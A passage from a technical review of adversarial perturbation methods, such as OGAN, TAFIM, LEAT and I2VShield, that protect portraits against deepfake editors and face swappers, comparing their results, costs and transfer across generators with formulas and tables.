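| ResNet-18 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 94, 60, 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 99, 88, 5 |

The last column follows the order of the three before it. The detectors were nearly useless against normal StarGAN edits, and ordinary disruption did not help much. When the loss included the detector, they caught most of the edits, but results varied with the instruction. For brown hair, by the same calculation, 64 out of 100 edits still passed ResNet-50.

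The ResNet-18 figures are the least certain. They imply that this detector recognised only 60 per cent of real photographs, but in another test in the paper it accepted 98 per cent of them. In that same test, Xception accepted 98 per cent of the protected portraits and 99 per cent of the clean ones, so the fourth term seems to have worked.

The benefit depends heavily on which detector P was trained with. On GANimation edits, going by the paper's table labels, Xception's F1 score was 0.89 when P had been trained with Xception, 0.77 with ResNet-18 and 0.68 with ResNet-50. Without protection it was 0.74, so training P with ResNet-50 made detection slightly worse. P may have learned partly to trigger one detector's quirks as well as to spoil the picture.

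Wang replies that the same developer will probably run both the protection and the detector, and so will know which detector to use. That is plausible for a single platform, but less so when strangers can download a woman's portrait from one site and post it on another.

### An opponent that reacts

AdvGAN's basic version and DeepFake Disrupter both train against a target model that is already trained. But a manipulator may train a new face swapper, possibly on the protected pictures. *OGAN* (Segalis and Galili, 2020) presents a perturbation generator designed for this situation.

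In their scenario, the manipulator has a video of person A and wants to replace A's face with B's. He trains one autoencoder for each face, with a shared encoder, on about 5,000 pictures per person. Some of A's pictures probably come from the video itself, so he may use the protected frames twice, first as training data and then as the input for the fake. In the case Yang and colleagues studied, the fake's input was instead an unprotected picture of somebody else.

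In slightly simplified notation, the problem is

$$\min_{P} \sum_{x \in V} L_{adv}\big(f_A(x+P(x,N_x)),\; N_x(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (f_A, f_B) \in \arg\min\, \big[\mathcal{L}_A(X_A') + \mathcal{L}_B(X_B)\big]$$

V is the set of video frames, and f_A and f_B are the two autoencoders. X_A′ contains A's pictures, with the video frames in their protected form, and X_B contains B's pictures. N_x is a small rotation and shift chosen at random for each frame.

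This is a bilevel problem, meaning its constraint is itself an optimisation problem. Changing P changes the protected frames, which changes the swapper trained on them, which changes how well P works. Solving the problem exactly would require training a new swapper for every version of P.

Segalis and Galili approximate it by alternating between training P and training the swapper. They first train an ordinary swapper for 200,000 steps. Then, for each batch of video frames, they update P several times against the current swapper, make protected versions of the frames, and update the swapper on them. They also keep training the swapper on the other pictures of A and B. P's last layer limits each output to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by ε, so the perturbation never exceeds the budget of 2 levels out of 255 and the loss needs no size penalty.

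P is trained to make the swapper draw each face slightly rotated and shifted. The displacement differs from frame to frame, so the face in the fake jitters. Segalis and Galili measured how much the protection increased the average difference between consecutive frames of the fake. They compared OGAN with PGD, which ran 1,000 steps on each image and pushed the output away from the normal fake.

| Manipulator's swapper | PGD, swapper trained on protected frames | OGAN, swapper trained on protected frames | PGD, swapper trained without them | OGAN, swapper trained without them |
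|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, same second face | 1.9% | 6.1% | 27.0% | 18.4% |
| Same design, new second face | 0.6% | 1.8% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| dfl-sae | 5.9% | 7.5% | 23.2% | 16.9% |
| realface | 15.9% | 14.9% | 35.9% | 28.0% |

OGAN did better than PGD in three of the four tests when the swapper had trained on the protected frames, and worse in all four when it had not. Training against a swapper that adapts seems to make the perturbations somewhat more durable, but less effective against a swapper that has not trained on them.

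Training on the protected frames greatly weakened both methods, even though only 444 of A's roughly 5,000 pictures carried a perturbation. Segalis and Galili describe the artefacts as clearly noticeable in the video, even with an increase of only 6.1 per cent. In the first of the four tests, the effect after 500,000 training steps was still 5.4 per cent for OGAN and 2.1 per cent for PGD. All these results come from one video of one person.

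### An opponent that is still learning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Initiative Defense against Facial Manipulation*, also alternate, but for another reason. They want to protect against an attribute editor whose parameters they don't know, so they train P against a surrogate. They say that training against a finished surrogate works poorly because even an untrained P disrupts its edits, so the loss looks good from the start and P gets stuck in a poor solution.

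They therefore start both networks from scratch. In each round, they train the surrogate for one ordinary step on clean portraits, then update P against the surrogate in its current state. The surrogate never trains on perturbed portraits in this task, so although it keeps changing, it doesn't adapt to P as OGAN's swapper does.

P's loss includes a discriminator term that keeps the protected portraits looking natural. The loss also falls when the distance between edits is large, when the surrogate fails to change an edited portrait back to its original attribute, and when the surrogate's own discriminator rejects the outputs.

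Huang and colleagues then attacked editors trained on a different set of 100,000 portraits. The table shows success rates for adding glasses, with a budget of 0.05.

| Manipulator's editor | Per-image method of Ruiz and colleagues | P, without alternation | P, with alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the surrogate | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| Deeper version of that design | 4% | 85% | 90% |
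| Plain convolutional network | 54% | 67% | 93% |
| U-Net | 3% | 45% | 100% |

The success rate without alternation was already 95 per cent against the matching design, so a finished surrogate is still useful. The explanation also does not fit well with the finding that random noise barely disturbs a generator, although an untrained network's output is not quite random noise. The largest gains came with editors unlike the surrogate, which suggests another explanation. A surrogate that changes at every step is in effect a long series of slightly different models, so P can't rely on the quirks of any one of them.

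The per-image method did badly even against the matching design. It probably fitted each perturbation too closely to one surrogate's parameters.

The same paper also covers face reenactment, where the manipulator trains a model on a video of the victim and then controls her expression. Here P does have to account for training on perturbed data, so the program updates a temporary copy of the model on protected frames and measures how much worse it has become. On a speech by Angela Merkel, with a target of the same U-Net design as the surrogate, alternation raised the success rate from 34 to 100 per cent. Three other designs reached 100 per cent without alternation, but this is weak evidence because Huang and colleagues counted results that were poor to begin with as successes.

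### Choosing the output in advance

The protector can also train P to make the editing program produce one particular output, instead of pushing the edit away from normal. *TAFIM* (Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner, 2021) uses plain colours: white for pSp, an encoder for the StyleGAN image generator; blue for the face swapper SimSwap; and red for StyleCLIP, which edits faces from text. The colour shows which program someone used. A blank rectangle also avoids the problem Qu and colleagues raise, that a deformed face is still recognisable as the victim's.

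P receives the portrait together with a pattern g that is the same for every portrait, and training adjusts both. For a target colour Y, the loss for one portrait is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert G(x+P(x,g)) - Y \rVert_2 + \lVert G(x+g) - Y \rVert_2 + \lambda\big(\lVert P(x,g)\rVert_2 + \lVert g \rVert_2\big)$$

The shared pattern has to protect images on its own as well as serve as a hint for P. Aneja and colleagues found that P did better with the hint than without it. In ID-Guard, Qu and colleagues similarly run PGD on a batch of faces against a surrogate that reconstructs faces, then use the average of the resulting perturbations as a starting point, since an untrained P contains no information about which structures are effective.

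Training can also prepare P for what happens to a picture after publication. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a rounded value doesn't change when the input moves slightly, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and P would learn nothing. During training, Aneja and colleagues replace rounding with the smooth function

$$x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

which agrees with rounding at whole numbers and still has a usable slope between them. The program picks a random compression quality from 1 to 99 at every step. When they tested with real JPEG compression at quality 30, P did better after this training than after training at a fixed quality of 80. A PGD search can include the same function, but it has to repeat the work for each portrait.

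### Perturbations for video models

The case for a trained network is strongest when the target takes a lot of computation to run. A model that turns a portrait into a video denoises many frames over many steps, and PGD has to trace gradients back through that process for every portrait. In *I2VShield*, Guo, Qu and Lu (2026) trained perturbation generators against three such models: CogVideoX-5B, Wan2.1-14B and OpenSora-V2-11B. All three are diffusion transformers, which use attention layers to relate the parts of the video to one another and to the text prompt.

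Instead of generating complete videos, the training program picks one denoising step at random and runs the frozen model on the clean and the protected portrait with the same prompt and noise. P's loss falls as the difference between the model's internal attention features in the two runs grows. Training P alongside a discriminator made the protected portraits more similar to the clean ones. The published quality scores correspond to a root mean square change of about 6 levels out of 255 with the discriminator and nearly 8 without it.

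| Target | Memory, PhotoGuard | Memory, I2VShield | Trillions of operations, PhotoGuard | Trillions of operations, I2VShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 22.4 GB | 9.5 GB | 1,438 | 2.2 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 40.9 GB | 12.3 GB | 2,134 | 5.0 |
| OpenSora-V2-11B | 34.7 GB | 9.8 GB | 378 | 14.6 |

These are costs per portrait and exclude training. Each target also needs its own perturbation generator.

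The effect on the videos was modest. On Wan2.1, a score for how consistently the subject keeps its appearance (maximum 1) fell from 0.878 to 0.829, compared with 0.838 for PhotoGuard and 0.865 for random noise. On CogVideoX, the score fell only from 0.911 to 0.896, and image quality hardly changed. The paper's example videos show more obvious damage, such as distorted faces and a subject that gradually changes into something else.

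P also takes a text prompt as input, which is a practical difficulty because the manipulator writes his prompt after the portrait is public. Leaving the prompt out may not weaken the protection much. In a comparison on portraits, including it improved one of three measures of damage, slightly improved another, and worsened the third.

### Which of these methods are GANs

The phrase "using GANs to attack GANs" describes these methods only loosely. The network that produces the perturbation is always generative, but it is part of a GAN only if it is trained against a discriminator.

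| Method | Does P train against a discriminator? | Target | Does the opponent change while P trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Yes | Classifiers | Only in dynamic distillation |
| DeepFake Disrupter | No, it uses a fixed detector | StarGAN, GANimation and a face animation model | No |
| OGAN | No | Face-swapping autoencoders | Yes, in response to P |
| Initiative Defense | Yes | Attribute editors trained like StarGAN, and face reenactment | Yes |
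| TAFIM | No | StyleGAN-based editors and a face swapper | No |
| I2VShield | Yes | Video diffusion transformers | No |

Of the six, only Initiative Defense, in its attribute-editing form, clearly uses a GAN as both the attacker and the target. OGAN, despite its name, uses a GAN for neither. The discriminator and the detector are easy to confuse because both separate real images from artificial ones. AdvGAN's discriminator changes throughout training and compares protected photographs with clean ones. DeepFake Disrupter's detector stays fixed and classifies both the edited image and the protected portrait.

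### When training pays for itself

Training is expensive because every step runs the target generator forwards and backwards, just as a PGD step does. If training takes T such passes and PGD would take K passes per portrait, the two cost the same after

$$N = \frac{T}{K}$$

portraits, ignoring the small cost of running P. Two million training passes, for example, cost as much as 20-step PGD on 100,000 portraits.

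The break-even point can come much sooner. Aneja and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on one portrait at a time. Each step runs the target twice, once with P's perturbation and once with the shared pattern alone, for 200,000 passes in total. Their PGD comparison used 100 steps per portrait, so the break-even point is about 2,000 portraits. It is higher for a method that also trains its opponent.

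The time a trained network saves per portrait varies widely. TAFIM took 10.66 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while PGD took 17.5 seconds, about 1,600 times as long. On StarGAN, Wang measured 0.062 seconds for a trained network and 0.551 seconds for PGD, about nine times as long. The gap grows with the number of PGD steps and the size of the target model.

If a woman has only twenty portraits to protect, PGD takes far less total computation than training P. But someone else can train P once and give it to her, and she then needs neither a graphics processor nor a copy of the target generator. On an ordinary processor, TAFIM ran in 78 milliseconds and used 117 megabytes of memory, which would suit a phone camera or a website that protects every upload.

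### What one network for all portraits gives up

A perfect search on each portrait can never do worse than a shared network with the same budget:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x, P(x))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\eta} L(x,\eta)\Big]$$

L(x, η) denotes the damage that perturbation η does to the edit of x. The search on the right can always return P(x) if nothing better exists. P has a limited number of parameters and must produce a pattern for each portrait in one run, without feedback from the target.

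Real searches are not perfect, however, and Wang's comparison with PGD is mixed.

| Target | Mean squared error, PGD | Mean squared error, P | Success, PGD | Success, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.532 | 0.326 | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation | 0.064 | 0.073 | 79% | 82% |
| First Order Motion Model | 0.280 | 0.320 | 100% | 91% |

On StarGAN, P caused about a fifth as much error as PGD, but still far more than the success threshold of 0.05. Some of the difference may come from the detector terms in P's loss, which compete with distortion. On GANimation, P did slightly better than PGD, but iterative FGSM did better than both, with an error of 0.120 and 89 per cent success. The last model animates a portrait with movements from a video. On that model, P caused the higher average error but failed on 9 per cent of the tests, so its effect must have been less consistent.

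In TAFIM, by contrast, Aneja and colleagues found that P came closer to the target colour than PGD at every level of perturbation plotted, and that PGD left more portraits on which the attack had largely failed. Training on thousands of faces may help P avoid poor solutions where a search on one face gets stuck. The test probably also favours P, because P's loss penalises the total size of the perturbation, while PGD changes every pixel with its signed steps and limits only the largest change. Xiao and colleagues report a similar result for a publicly available digit classifier hardened by adversarial training, whose accuracy fell to 88.9 per cent under AdvGAN but only to 93.7 per cent under PGD.

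PGD is still more flexible. A protector with access to the target can check its output on her own portrait and continue the search if the edit looks too good. P produces only one perturbation for the portrait. If she has the target, she could refine that perturbation with a few PGD steps, but she would lose much of the convenience.

How well P works also depends on its training pictures. TAFIM trained on one collection of faces and performed about as well on two others, but all three contain high-quality portraits. A group photograph or a face half hidden by a hand could be harder to protect.

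P is also trained for a particular budget, aim and target, so it may need retraining when a new version of the editor comes out. PGD can run against the new version the same day.

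## Protection against generators it was not made for

Someone who posts a portrait seldom knows which program a stranger will use to edit it. The portrait may carry a perturbation that ruins StarGAN's edits, but the stranger may use a face swapper instead. Whether the perturbation still protects the portrait depends on transfer, which is its effect on generators it was not made for.

Results so far are mixed. Initiative Defense trained against a surrogate model and then disrupted editors of four different designs, but all the editors had learned the same kind of edit from similar portraits. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways, and GANs and diffusion models are trained very differently.

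### When a perturbation should carry over

The toy calculation for the Jacobian gives a feel for the problem. There, a perturbation of 0.05 per input, with its signs matched to 1,000 weights of ±0.02, moved the output by 1.0. Suppose a second generator has weights of the same size, but their signs agree with the first generator's in only 550 places. Then 550 contributions push one way and 450 push back:

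$$(550-450) \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.1$$

That is a tenth of the effect on the first generator and about three times what random signs usually achieve. With 750 matching signs, the output would move by 0.5. Squared error exaggerates the drop in effect, because a tenth of the movement gives a hundredth of the squared error.

The signs agree perfectly when two generators share a component. Many face swappers contain the same face recogniser, which is why NullSwap can disturb swappers it was not trained against. Many open diffusion editors reuse the image encoder of Stable Diffusion. A perturbation that makes this encoder produce the wrong latent code gives all these editors the same bad starting point.

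If two generators share no component, a perturbation made for one may still work on the other because both have to represent faces and so may learn similar features. This is a weaker reason to expect protection than a shared component, since two encoders can represent clean portraits similarly and still react to different faint patterns. Xiao and colleagues' static copy of a classifier had this problem when the target had a different design.

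### One perturbation for several models

The protector can fit her perturbation to several generators at once in the hope that it also works on others. CMUA-Watermark, from 2022, does this using the same pattern for every photograph. Its search attacks several face editors in turn on batches of portraits. It averages the updates from the portraits in a batch, blends the result with the pattern found so far, and automatically looks for a suitable step size for each model. Applying the finished pattern takes a single addition. However, a manipulator who obtains the pattern can subtract it from any portrait that carries it.

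Shim and Yoon (2023), in *LEAT*, attack the latent codes instead of the finished pictures. If E_k is the encoder of the k-th generator, the problem is

$$\max_{\eta}\; \sum_k L\big(E_k(x),\, E_k(x+\eta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The formula omits the instruction because these generators use it only after encoding. This matters for an editor such as StyleCLIP, which accepts any text, because the protector can't cycle through a list of edits as she can with StarGAN.

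Shim and Yoon fitted each perturbation to four generators: StyleCLIP, the diffusion-based attribute editor DiffAE, the face swapper SimSwap, and ICface, which transfers expressions. They protected 500 portraits with a budget of 0.05 and compared LEAT with a search that attacks the output images for a few known instructions. They counted the protection as successful if the pixel error exceeded 0.05, the identity loss (the distance between the two edits according to a face recogniser) exceeded 0.6, or LPIPS exceeded 0.4.

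| Success rate | Attack on output images | LEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four generators, known instructions | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| Average of four generators, new instructions | 84.7% | 87.5% |
| All four at once, known instructions | 60.2% | 51.0% |
| All four at once, new instructions | 50.2% | 56.2% |

LEAT does slightly better when the instructions are new, but even then it does worse on DiffAE, with 63.2 per cent against 88.6. Its clearer advantage is speed. It doesn't have to generate images during the search, and it ran about 46 times as fast.

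Combining the models turned out to need some care. The gradient for one encoder can be many times longer than the gradient for another, in which case a plain sum follows the longest one and ignores the rest. With a plain average of the gradients, LEAT succeeded on 98.2 per cent of DiffAE's edits and on less than 1 per cent with each of the other three generators. Another published rule attacks whichever model currently shows the least damage. It got stuck on SimSwap, presumably because distances between SimSwap's codes are on a smaller scale. Shim and Yoon divide each gradient by its length before adding them:

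$$g = \sum_k \frac{\nabla_x L_k}{\lVert \nabla_x L_k \rVert_2}$$

This small change accounts for most of LEAT's success on several models.

However, the protector knew all four of those generators. To test whether the protection transferred to an unknown one, Shim and Yoon ran the protected portraits through StarGAN, which the search had not used.

| Measure on StarGAN | Random noise | Attack on output images | LEAT | Threshold for success |
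|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Identity loss | 0.157 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 0.6 |
| LPIPS | 0.221 | 0.346 | 0.380 | 0.4 |

LEAT did roughly twice as much damage as random noise of the same strength, so some of its effect transferred. But its averages missed all three of the paper's thresholds, even though this generator is exceptionally easy to disrupt when the protector has access to it.

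### Do the gradients of different models conflict?

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, offer an explanation for the trouble with mixed ensembles. They argue that diffusion models and GANs have such different training objectives that their pixel gradients are close to orthogonal, that is, at right angles:

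$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla_x L_D,\, \nabla_x L_G \rangle\big] \approx 0$$

L_D and L_G are the attack losses for a diffusion model and a GAN. The paper says that orthogonality between their gradients causes "destructive interference", but it doesn't report measured angles, and the conclusion doesn't follow from orthogonality alone. Two unrelated directions in a space of 200,000 pixel values are nearly always close to orthogonal. If two such gradients have equal length, a step along their sum still increases both losses, each at about 71 per cent (1/√2) of the rate for a step of the same length along its own gradient. A step along one gradient reduces the other loss only when the angle between the gradients is greater than 90 degrees.

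The results fit this milder reading fairly well. The table gives the MS-SSIM similarity score between the actual edit and the edit without an attack. A score of 1 means the two are identical, so a lower score means better protection. SDEdit edits a photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise with a diffusion model, here Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Perturbation | SDEdit | StarGAN v2 |
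|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.999 |
| Mist, made for diffusion models | 0.639 | 0.801 |
| Anti-Forgery, made for GANs | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0.681 | 0.650 |
| Sum after gradient correction (PCGrad) | 0.656 | 0.620 |
| ATFS, the new method | 0.512 | 0.523 |

The two specialised methods do much less against the generator they weren't made for. The plain sum keeps about four fifths of Mist's effect on SDEdit and three quarters of Anti-Forgery's effect on StarGAN. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other and leaves orthogonal gradients unchanged. It helped slightly, so the gradients probably conflicted at some steps.

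ATFS does considerably better than either sum. It chooses a target image with a strong pattern, such as stripes, and computes that image's features t_k with the encoder Φ_k of every generator. Then it looks for one perturbation that brings the portrait close to all of these targets:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_k \omega_k\, \lVert \Phi_k(x+\delta) - t_k \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

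The weights ω_k are usually equal, and the program normalises the gradients before adding them. Zhang and colleagues reason that the encoders represent similar content in similar ways, so moving towards the same stripes should require similar changes to the pixels. With a budget of 2 levels out of 255, ATFS did more damage to both editors than PCGrad did with 6.

In effect, ATFS is LEAT with a shared target. The comparison doesn't include LEAT, so the improvement could come from that target or from attacking encoders with normalised gradients. The paper also describes ATFS as extending to "unseen architectures", and shows this with VQ-VAE, a network that rebuilds images from a fixed set of codes. But the protector has to add VQ-VAE's encoder to the search first, so the result doesn't show that ATFS protects against a model she hasn't included.

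The only test without such access used DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning a diffusion model on pictures of one subject. The example pictures show that DreamBooth failed to learn the protected face. But if it was fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, the perturbation had already been fitted to Stable Diffusion's encoder.

### Querying the unknown model

If the unknown generator runs as an online service, the protector can send it pictures and look at the results. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, in *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks*, published in 2023, adapt several query attacks from classifiers to this situation. One of them estimates the gradient with random patterns δ_i:

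$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, L\big(G(x+\sigma\delta_i),\, r\big)$$

The program adds a small amount σ of each pattern to the portrait, measures the distance L between the returned edit and the reference r, and weights each pattern accordingly. This requires no access to the generator's parameters, but it takes hundreds of queries per portrait, and a service may notice them or cut the user off.

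Leaking Transferable Perturbations uses the first few attacks to make later ones shorter. In the leaking phase, it attacks a small set of portraits with a standard query attack, then uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns the resulting perturbations share. In the exploitation phase, it tries adding these patterns to a new portrait or subtracting them, one at a time, and keeps each change that helps. If progress stalls for 20 steps, it goes back to changing individual pixels.

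| Attack | Average queries, GANimation | Average queries, StarGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation as above | 598 | 1,001 |
| SimBA, which tries pixels one by one | 551 | 444 |
| Square Attack, a random search | 531 | 3,856 |
| Leaking Transferable Perturbations | 231 | 136 |

The new method succeeded in 98.8 per cent of nullifying attacks on GANimation and 100 per cent of distortion attacks on StarGAN. Half of the GANimation attacks took fewer than 20 queries. Perturbations for different faces evidently have a lot in common when the generator is the same, which also helps explain how a universal pattern such as CMUA-Watermark can work.

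The leaking phase also requires queries. On StarGAN it used about 46,000, an average of 928 for each combination of 10 portraits and five instructions. If the averages in the table leave these out, as they seem to, the method uses fewer total queries than SimBA only after about 150 attacks on StarGAN, or about 350 on GANimation. Someone with twenty portraits would do better with an ordinary query attack, unless somebody else had already found the patterns for that service and shared them.

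Ruiz and colleagues prefer queries to surrogate training because a surrogate requires a good guess at the network and the edit, and tens of thousands of suitable training pictures. Queries avoid both requirements, but the person protecting a photo has to know which service a stranger will use to edit it.

### Seven defences against eight generators

In most of these papers, the researchers choose their own generators and definition of success. In a benchmark published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Baek and colleagues tested seven defences against the same eight generators, using portraits of 256 by 256 pixels.

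Five of the defences search for a separate perturbation for each portrait, with full access to the target: PGD; the method from *Disrupting Deepfakes*, in a version that accounts for blur; DF-RAP, which accounts for JPEG compression; Anti-Forgery, which changes only colour, not brightness; and the latent attack of Kos and colleagues. The other two, SCOL and NullSwap, are trained networks that rebuild the portrait with its identity disturbed, and neither uses the target. SCOL works on latent codes and needs no external recogniser.

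The first table gives the mean squared difference between the edited protected portrait and the edited clean one. The first three generators edit attributes, and the others swap faces. DiffAE, DiffSwap and DiffFace are diffusion models.

| Generator | PGD | Disrupting Deepfakes | DF-RAP | Anti-Forgery | Latent attack | SCOL | NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.3715 | 0.3003 | 0.2694 | 1.6180 | 0.0958 | 0.0590 | 0.0054 |
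| StyleCLIP | 5.4086 | 0.3308 | 0.3917 | 0.8045 | 0.2117 | 0.0481 | 0.0108 |
| DiffAE | 0.1186 | 0.0178 | 0.0186 | 0.0020 | 0.0619 | 0.0546 | 0.0053 |
| SimSwap | 0.0440 | 0.0320 | 0.0238 | 0.0190 | 0.0123 | 0.0050 | 0.0060 |
| pSp-mix | 0.5427 | 0.1270 | 0.2104 | 0.2496 | 0.0830 | 0.0463 | 0.0044 |
| BlendFace | 0.0591 | 0.0233 | 0.0088 | 0.0383 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 |
| DiffSwap | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 | 0.0097 | 0.0051 | 0.0053 |
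| DiffFace | 0.0069 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 0.0065 | 0.0142 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 |

The error PGD causes is about 300 times as large on StarGAN as on DiffSwap, although PGD had full access to both. Anti-Forgery does even better than PGD on StarGAN but has almost no effect on DiffAE. The pattern is much the same on two other face datasets, FFHQ and VGGFace2-HQ.

The mean squared error of 5.4 for PGD on StyleCLIP needs a correction. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the error can't exceed 4 unless the generator's output leaves that range. The average signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to an error of about 0.8, so a few extreme outputs must have raised the mean.

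The second table gives CIDR, the measure of lost identity, for four of the defences.

| Generator | PGD | Anti-Forgery | Latent attack | NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| StyleCLIP | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| DiffAE | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| SimSwap | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| pSp-mix | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| BlendFace | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
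| DiffSwap | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| DiffFace | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

On StyleCLIP, PGD and NullSwap have nearly the same identity score, but their pixel errors differ by a factor of 500. The two measures can disagree this much because pixel error weights every pixel equally. A colour cast that shifts every value by 0.3 gives an error of 0.09 and leaves the face recognisable. Redrawing the eyes, nose and mouth over a tenth of the picture, with a typical change of 0.2, gives an error of 0.004 and may make the face look like a different person's. Baek and colleagues found negligible correlation between measures of different kinds across the benchmark.

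To combine the measures, they rank the seven defences on pixel error, LPIPS, CIDR and BRISQUE (which estimates visible defects without a reference picture), then average the four ranks. PGD comes first on five generators, Anti-Forgery on StarGAN, the latent attack on DiffSwap, and NullSwap on DiffFace. The average rank is convenient, but a protector who cares about only one kind of harm will find the corresponding measure more useful.

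The defences also changed the photographs by different amounts. The published quality scores for the StarGAN test imply a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255 for Anti-Forgery, 5 for PGD and DF-RAP, 8 for Baek and colleagues' reproduction of NullSwap, and 30 for SCOL. The original NullSwap changed photographs by only about 2 levels, so the benchmark may overstate how well it protects them.

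SCOL visibly alters portraits, and its results on attribute editors may reflect the editors carrying that alteration through to their output. The protected portraits differ from the originals by a mean squared error of 0.062, and the edits differ by 0.059 on StarGAN and 0.055 on DiffAE. Baek and colleagues count the differences in the edits as "non-trivial disruption".

### What robustness costs

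The StarGAN results put numbers on the trade-off between damage under ideal conditions and robustness to processing.

| Pixel error on StarGAN | PGD | Disrupting Deepfakes | DF-RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 1.3715 | 0.3003 | 0.2694 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.1190 | 0.0796 | 0.3342 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.0021 | 0.0596 | 0.1142 |
| Strong blur | 0.0562 | 0.3166 | 0.0185 |

Each defence is robust mainly to the processing it was designed to withstand. Before compression, PGD causes about five times as much error as DF-RAP, but after ordinary compression it causes about a fiftieth as much. DF-RAP, in turn, loses most of its effect under strong blur, while the blur-aware method keeps all of its effect.

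The latent attack, which had the best identity score on SimSwap, is fragile too. Compression at quality 70 lowers its CIDR there from 0.61 to 0.05, while the blur-aware method's stays at 0.38.

Baek and colleagues summarise this with a robustness score, which is the damage after processing divided by the damage before it, capped at 1 and averaged over several measures. The score has to be read together with the damage itself, because a method that does little damage can still score highly. On DiffAE, Anti-Forgery has the highest of the seven scores, but it hardly disturbed that generator even before processing.

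The low scores on DiffSwap, between 0.35 and 0.46, look like an error. The BRISQUE values there are positive without processing and negative with it, so their ratio is negative. Recalculating PGD's score from the published tables shows that this one ratio accounts for the entire shortfall.

### How little transfers

Baek and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the damage a perturbation does to a new generator by the damage from a perturbation made for that generator. They report an average of 0.44 for PGD on StarGAN, which seems to mean that nearly half the protection carries over.

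The pixel errors suggest otherwise. The next table compares PGD with CMUA, which was fitted to DiffAE and SimSwap together. The two middle columns are calculated from published differences.

| Generator | PGD made for this generator | PGD made for DiffAE | PGD made for SimSwap | CMUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAE | 0.1186 | 0.1186 | – | 0.0211 |
| SimSwap | 0.0440 | – | 0.0440 | 0.0115 |
| StarGAN | 1.3715 | 0.0496 | 0.0515 | 0.0562 |
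| StyleCLIP | 5.4086 | 0.0037 | 0.0061 | 0.0122 |
| pSp-mix | 0.5427 | 0.0019 | 0.0035 | 0.0062 |
| BlendFace | 0.0591 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

On StarGAN, less than 4 per cent of PGD's squared error transfers, and even less transfers on the others. The average of 0.44 is much higher partly because it includes BRISQUE. Undamaged pictures have a BRISQUE score well above zero, so the BRISQUE ratio stays high even when nothing transfers.

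CMUA causes a larger error than PGD on all four new generators, but the gain is always below 0.01, and on BlendFace the damage is still practically nil. Its loss on the known models is large, with 82 per cent less error than PGD on DiffAE and 74 per cent less on SimSwap. Baek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ensembles generalise better with only a slight loss on the known models.

LEAT lost much less effectiveness. Its error on DiffAE was 0.0605, compared with 0.0619 for the latent attack made for DiffAE alone, and its CIDR on SimSwap was 0.58, compared with 0.61. Its results on new generators are unusable because the published pixel errors match CMUA's to four decimal places on all four generators, probably through a copying mistake.

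### Diffusion models

Diffusion models were the hardest targets in the benchmark, even for a fully informed protector. The pixel-based attacks may have had no effect on DiffFace. Their errors were between 0.0064 and 0.0069, and the latent attack's error fell to 0.0071 once strong blur had destroyed most of its effect on identity. Two runs of DiffFace may therefore differ by about 0.007 even without an attack.

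Part of the reason appears in the full results of Baek and colleagues' test of PGD on DiffAE with different numbers of denoising steps.

| Denoising steps | Pixel error | LPIPS | CIDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1200 | 0.411 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.0376 | 0.399 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.0224 | 0.323 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.0206 | 0.302 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 0.0193 | 0.279 | 0.041 |

More than 80 per cent of the fall in pixel error happens between 10 and 20 denoising steps. LPIPS hardly changes over that range and is still at two thirds of its starting value after 200 steps, so the pictures still look different to a viewer. Repeated denoising probably weakens the perturbation, as Baek and colleagues believe. But if PGD optimised each perturbation for 10 denoising steps, running more steps changes the target, and part of the fall is ordinary failure to transfer. Rerunning PGD for each number of steps would separate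 the two effects.

Many diffusion editors have an easier point of attack. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion first compresses the photograph into a latent code with an encoder E, does all of its denoising on the code, and then decodes the result. PhotoGuard's encoder attack needs only the first part:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

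The target z_target can be the latent code of a plain grey image. The editor then receives a code that says little about the photograph, whatever the manipulator types as his prompt. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack covers the whole editor G instead:

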